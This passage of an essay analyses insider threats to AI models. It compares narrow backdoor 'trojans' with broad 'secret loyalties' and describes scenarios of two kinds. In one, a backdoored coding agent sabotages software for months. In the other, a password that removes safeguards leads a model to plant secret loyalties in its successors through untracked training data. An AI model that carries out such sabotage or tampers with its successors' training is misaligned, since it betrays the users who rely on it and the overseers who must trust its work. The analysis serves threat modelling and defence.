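Davidson and his colleagues made the same distinction between the designs in the 2025 report for Forethought. They accepted that someone might plant a "trojan" that controls a model's behavior on a few rare inputs. They reserved the term "secret loyalty" for a model that works reliably and flexibly for its true controllers, and thought that secretly planting one in a prominent model would be very difficult at that time. In January 2026, Davidson still thought that black-box audits could probably catch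 a secret loyalty. The narrow loyalties that evaded such audits a few months later do not contradict this view, because they were much less flexible than those he had in mind.

Davidson nevertheless lists the password-free loyalty first among the three attacks that worry him most, because it could spread through a company's successive models without further help. He and Banerjee rank attacks by how bad they could become, whereas an estimate of what an insider would do this year depends on how feasible each one is. Both rankings can be right, since a standing agent that is one-twentieth as likely as a narrow implant still accounts for more of the expected harm if it would do more than 20 times the damage.

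Narrow implants can do a great deal of damage too. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a coding agent sabotages American software for nine months before its developer discovers the backdoor. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell which code is safe, so companies and the government have to rewrite years of infrastructure. The harm comes from how many people rely on the model, which does not scheme. A narrow implant in a widely used agent could therefore be worse than a broad one in a model that few people trust with anything important.

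An insider could also use the narrow design to get the broader one. In Davidson's path from a safeguard-removing password to catastrophe, an insider uses the password to get unrestricted help from a capable model, then has that model insert a secret loyalty into its successors, for example by hacking into the training process and adding data that nobody tracks. The insider only has to plant a simple backdoor, and the AI does the harder work. A developer that dismissed the password as narrow would miss that it can lead to models with a full covert agenda.
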